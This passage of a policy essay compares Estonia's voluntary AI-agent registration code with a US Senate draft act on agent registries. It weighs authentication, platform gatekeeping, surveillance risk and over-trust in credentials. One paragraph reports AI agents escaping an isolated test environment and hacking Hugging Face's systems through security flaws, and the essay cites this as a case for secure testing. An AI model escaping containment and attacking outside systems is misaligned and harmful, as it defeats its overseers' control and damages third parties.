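The bill that followed was more limited. Under the October draft, a person could register an additional code for an agent, and a shared register would link the code to that person so that authorities could check on whose behalf the agent was acting. The government had first planned to let both people and companies register several agents. It narrowed this to one agent per individual and will assess the results before going further, according to Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia's AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026), which cites the public broadcaster ERR.

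Economy and Industry Minister Liina Vahtras defends the plan by arguing that the state should regulate agents because of the risks people already take with them. People let agents read their email, review their bank balances and buy flights, and sometimes hand over credit card details. In *Before we power businesses with AI agents*, Vahtras (2026) had already presented registration as a response to an "accountability gap".

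The draft had a 12-day consultation, and practitioners, state bodies and lawyers criticised it, according to Деловые ведомости's *Министр экономики хочет ускорить принятие закона об ИИ-агентах, критики призывают к осторожности* (2026), a report in a Russian-language business paper. Cybernetica, a company that helped design Estonia's digital government, sent 11 pages of comments calling the draft incomplete and contradictory, and potentially dangerous if adopted as written. By the deadline, only the State Chancellery had approved the draft, and no ministry had.

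Arne Ansper, Cybernetica's development manager, said that registration alone would not make an agent secure. An agent would also need strong authentication and a way to sign that is as secure as the ID card, Mobile-ID and Smart-ID that Estonians use. He warned that overall security could fall if agents had weaker protection and broad authority from their users.

Ansper's objection is convincing, because a code is only an identifier and does not authenticate the agent that quotes it. Vahtras replied that the codes would not give agents identities of their own and would help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name. That reply addresses fears about legal personhood but not Ansper's objection. If a service cannot authenticate the agent, a dishonest owner could make a purchase and blame the agent for it. An agent that logs in with its owner's Smart-ID would still look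 like the owner.

The limit of one agent per person keeps the trial small but makes the results less useful. The purchasing agent would fall outside the trial because it belongs to a firm and works with a sub-agent. The trial also would not test how authority passes from one agent to another.

Estonia's government approved a bill on a code for AI agents on 12 November, but it needs parliament's approval to become law. The bill aims to make an agent's actions distinguishable from a person's, and to keep them safe, controllable and linked to a specific person, according to Деловые ведомости's *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику* (2026). Supporters called the plan bold, and critics called it a publicity stunt. According to Teige's *Estonia's Code for AI* (2026), the bill would amend the Public Information Act and let people register a code. Registration therefore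 appears to be voluntary.

| | AI AGENT Act (US) | Agent code (Estonia) |
|---|---|---|
| What it certifies | That the provider meets its duties to users, by its own statement or a certifier's | That a particular person has registered an agent |
| What it discloses | Registration status to platforms; the agent's records to its user | The person behind the agent, to authorities |
| Whom it binds | Providers that use the platforms' agent interfaces, and the large platforms themselves | Individuals who choose to register, with one agent each |
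| Status | Introduced on 21 July 2026; in committee in late July | Approved by the government on 12 November 2026; requires a vote in parliament |

Neither proposal would require every agent to carry a credential. Warner's draft makes registration a condition of guaranteed access to large platforms, and Estonia's code is optional. The proposals also cover very different things. Warner's draft regulates how an agent treats its user but does little to help a seller find that user. Estonia's code does identify the user, though in its narrowed form it seems to provide little assurance about the agent.

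### Users and agents outside the scheme

Critics of requiring credentials point out that people who plan to cause harm will not register. A scammer can have an agent work through a browser and pass it off as a person. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that Warner's bill does not address agents that control a user's browser, because it is written for agents that enter through a separate "door".

To promote the bill, Warner cited an incident that illustrates the objection. On 16 July, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, announced that AI agents had hacked part of its systems. Five days later, OpenAI reported that the agents were its own and had escaped from a supposedly isolated test. The evaluator METR investigated and found that about 700 agents carried out the attack. A registry would not have stopped them, since they got in through security flaws and no customer had sent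 them. The incident is a better argument for secure testing, which Warner proposes in a separate bill.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, create a similar gap. Warner's draft addresses it by treating people who run agents for themselves as providers. They would have to register, as companies do, and would owe fiduciary duties to themselves. The FTC would struggle to find hobbyists who ignored the rule, and could do little about those in other countries.

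The usual reply is that a scheme can be useful without catching everyone. Many bad orders come from honest users whose agents make mistakes. Those users have a reason to register if registering gets their agents onto a platform that would otherwise block them, as Amazon tried to block Perplexity's shopping agent.

A service can also avoid the need to detect agents by applying the same rule to everyone. The shelving supplier could give credit only to buyers who present either a signed grant from a company or proof of their own identity. An agent would then gain nothing by posing as an employee. This works for purchases on credit, but it would be excessive for reading a price list, and it would not have helped Shambaugh.

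### Platforms as gatekeepers

A platform that offers its own shopping agent has a reason to find fault with its rivals' credentials. If a law merely allowed platforms to decide which credentials were acceptable and to refuse agents without them, Amazon could demand a certificate that few of Alexa's competitors could get.

Warner's draft would let a platform set security and privacy standards only to the extent reasonably needed to address a threat, and the FTC would publish those standards. A platform that turned an agent away under them would have to give the provider its reasons, report the refusal to the FTC and allow time to fix the problem, provisionally 14 days. Any fees would have to be proportionate to the cost, complexity and risk of giving access.

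These rules are sensible, but they favour the platform in close cases. The agent can stay locked out while its provider fixes the problem. On appeal, the FTC may overturn a refusal that is arbitrary, capricious or unsupported by the platform's evidence, so a refusal that is merely overcautious could stand. The draft sets no deadline for the FTC's decision, and a small developer could run out of money before the FTC rules. Public reports of refusals would at least let outsiders see whether a platform rejects its competitors' agents more often than others.

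PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Let Consumers Bring Their Own AI Agents* traces the idea to older disputes over access to networks. In the Carterfone decision of 1968, US regulators made telephone monopolies let customers connect their own devices. AT&T then required customers to rent a protective device from it, supposedly for the network's safety, until regulators replaced this requirement in the 1970s with a registration scheme for equipment. Neutral registration opened the network to competitors. The comparison with AI agents has limits, because a telephone does the same thing every day, so a regulator who tests one unit learns a good deal about all the others of that model.

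Fixed costs also favour large companies, even if every platform behaves fairly. An audit that costs €50,000 adds €50 per customer for a developer with 1,000 customers and five cents for one with a million. Self-attestation is cheaper but makes the credential less informative. Estonia avoids private gatekeepers by having the state keep the register, but anyone the state refused could not register elsewhere.

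### Registers and surveillance

A register that links agents to people could help a government monitor those people. The code reveals little, but if services looked it up in the state register each time an agent arrived, the register's log could show which services the agent had visited. The log would be detailed for an agent that handles its owner's email, banking and travel.

In 2025, an inspection found that Estonia's Financial Intelligence Unit had used the country's enforcement register to obtain bank statements without an adequate legal basis or the account holders' consent, according to Daily Baltic's *Parliament approves rules for financial intelligence unit to regain bank-data access* (2026). The justice minister suspended the unit's access for more than a year, until parliament agreed on rules in October 2026. The finance minister called the interruption disproportionate. The unit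 had a legitimate job to do, so the case shows how easily officials can stretch a register's purpose without intending to spy on the public.

Estonia's main response to such worries is a data tracker that shows people which state bodies have looked at their data. It covers 22 databases, whose owners take part voluntarily, and has exposed several cases of misuse and a cyberattack. A bill the government approved in November would extend it to about 300 databases, including those of the police and the security service, according to Daily Baltic's *Estonia moves to expand data tracker to 300 databases* (2026). People under surveillance would be notified only after the proceedings had ended.

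An agent register could reasonably go into the tracker from its first day. That would deter casual snooping but would not stop a thief from copying the register or a later government from changing the law. A safer design would let services check a signed credential, with a different pseudonym for each service, without contacting the state. The state would then know that a person has an agent, but not which services the agent uses.

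The FTC's registry would raise fewer concerns of this kind, because it would mostly list companies. But people who run their own agents would have to put their names on a government list to use software that others can get from a registered company.

### Unearned trust in certified agents

In a summary, Senator Mark Warner's office (2026) promises a registry of "trusted, secure AI agents". Under the draft, however, a provider could get an agent listed by attesting to its own compliance, before anyone had evaluated the claim. TRUSTe's seal misled website visitors even though only a private company backed it, and people may trust a government's list more.

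Too much trust in a credential can cancel its benefit. Suppose a supplier receives 100 fraudulent orders in a year and stops 60 of them by asking strangers for a deposit. Registration then halves the number of attempts, and the supplier, reassured, drops the deposit. It now suffers 50 frauds instead of 40, even though the registry has worked as intended.

Supporters can reply that this is a problem of wording. The registry could give each agent a plain status, such as "self-declared", "under evaluation" or "assessed on 3 November for privacy only", and the law could stop providers from advertising registration as approval. The supplier's software could then waive the deposit only for claims about payment. These changes would help software, but would probably help less with a consumer who sees an official logo.

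### Narrower requirements

Most of the objections weaken if the requirement covers fewer agents.

| Where the law would require a credential | Main advantage | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | Payment services already identify their customers and see every payment | Harm without a payment, such as an attack on somebody's reputation |
| Regulated sectors, such as banking and health | A regulator with inspectors already exists | Ordinary trade, including the shelving order |
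| Highly autonomous agents | It targets agents that nobody supervises closely | Developers can understate the level |
| Services that admit agents | A regulator can find the services | Services may turn all agents away |

A credential requirement would be easiest to enforce for payments. The payment service could refuse any agent that lacks a signed grant from an identified customer, even if the agent runs on an open-weight model on a home computer. The rule could exempt agents whose total spending over time stays below a small limit.

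Sector rules would let regulators set stricter requirements where a mistake is serious. In a June letter to the US Treasury, Senator Mark Warner argued that agents in financial services especially should owe a duty of loyalty to the people they act for (Senator Mark Warner's office, 2026). His draft Act would also let the FTC set special terms for particular commercial settings. But one agent can work in several sectors in an afternoon. The purchasing agent might compare shelves, apply for trade credit and arrange insurance for the delivery, and only part of that work would need a credential.

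The danger grows as people supervise agents less, which is a reason to base the threshold for requiring credentials on autonomy. But a firm can escape such a threshold by having an employee click "approve" on every order without reading it. The threshold would work better if it depended on something an inspector can test, such as whether the payment tool lets the agent pay without a person's signature.

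The remaining option is to regulate the services that give agents access. The Estonian Information System Authority's *Reason Reserve / Aruait* describes a project examining how a public institution can verify an agent's authority, allow only suitable actions and keep responsibility traceable. A law could require marketplaces and banks to do the same, by whatever method they choose. Regulators would then deal with a limited number of known companies instead of millions of agents, some of them abroad.

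A service with too much liability will refuse agents. A marketplace that earns €1 on each order and must pay €500 for each fraudulent one loses money on agents once more than 0.2% of their orders are fraudulent. It would then turn away honest agents too, and might trust only its own. A duty to check agents therefore needs to come with a duty to admit those that pass, as in Warner's draft.

On this evidence, a general requirement is hard to justify, but a limited one for payments and purchases on credit looks reasonable. It would cover who the principal is and what the principal has allowed the agent to do, both of which issuers can check easily and reliably. Payment services and sellers would enforce it, applying the same rule to people and software. Claims about the agent's model, tools and failure rate could stay voluntary until testers can support them better. For the shelving order, the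 firm would need its company credential and the finance manager's signed grant. The supplier would then know whom to bill for the €1,700, but would still have to check that the agent had ordered a sensible number of shelves.
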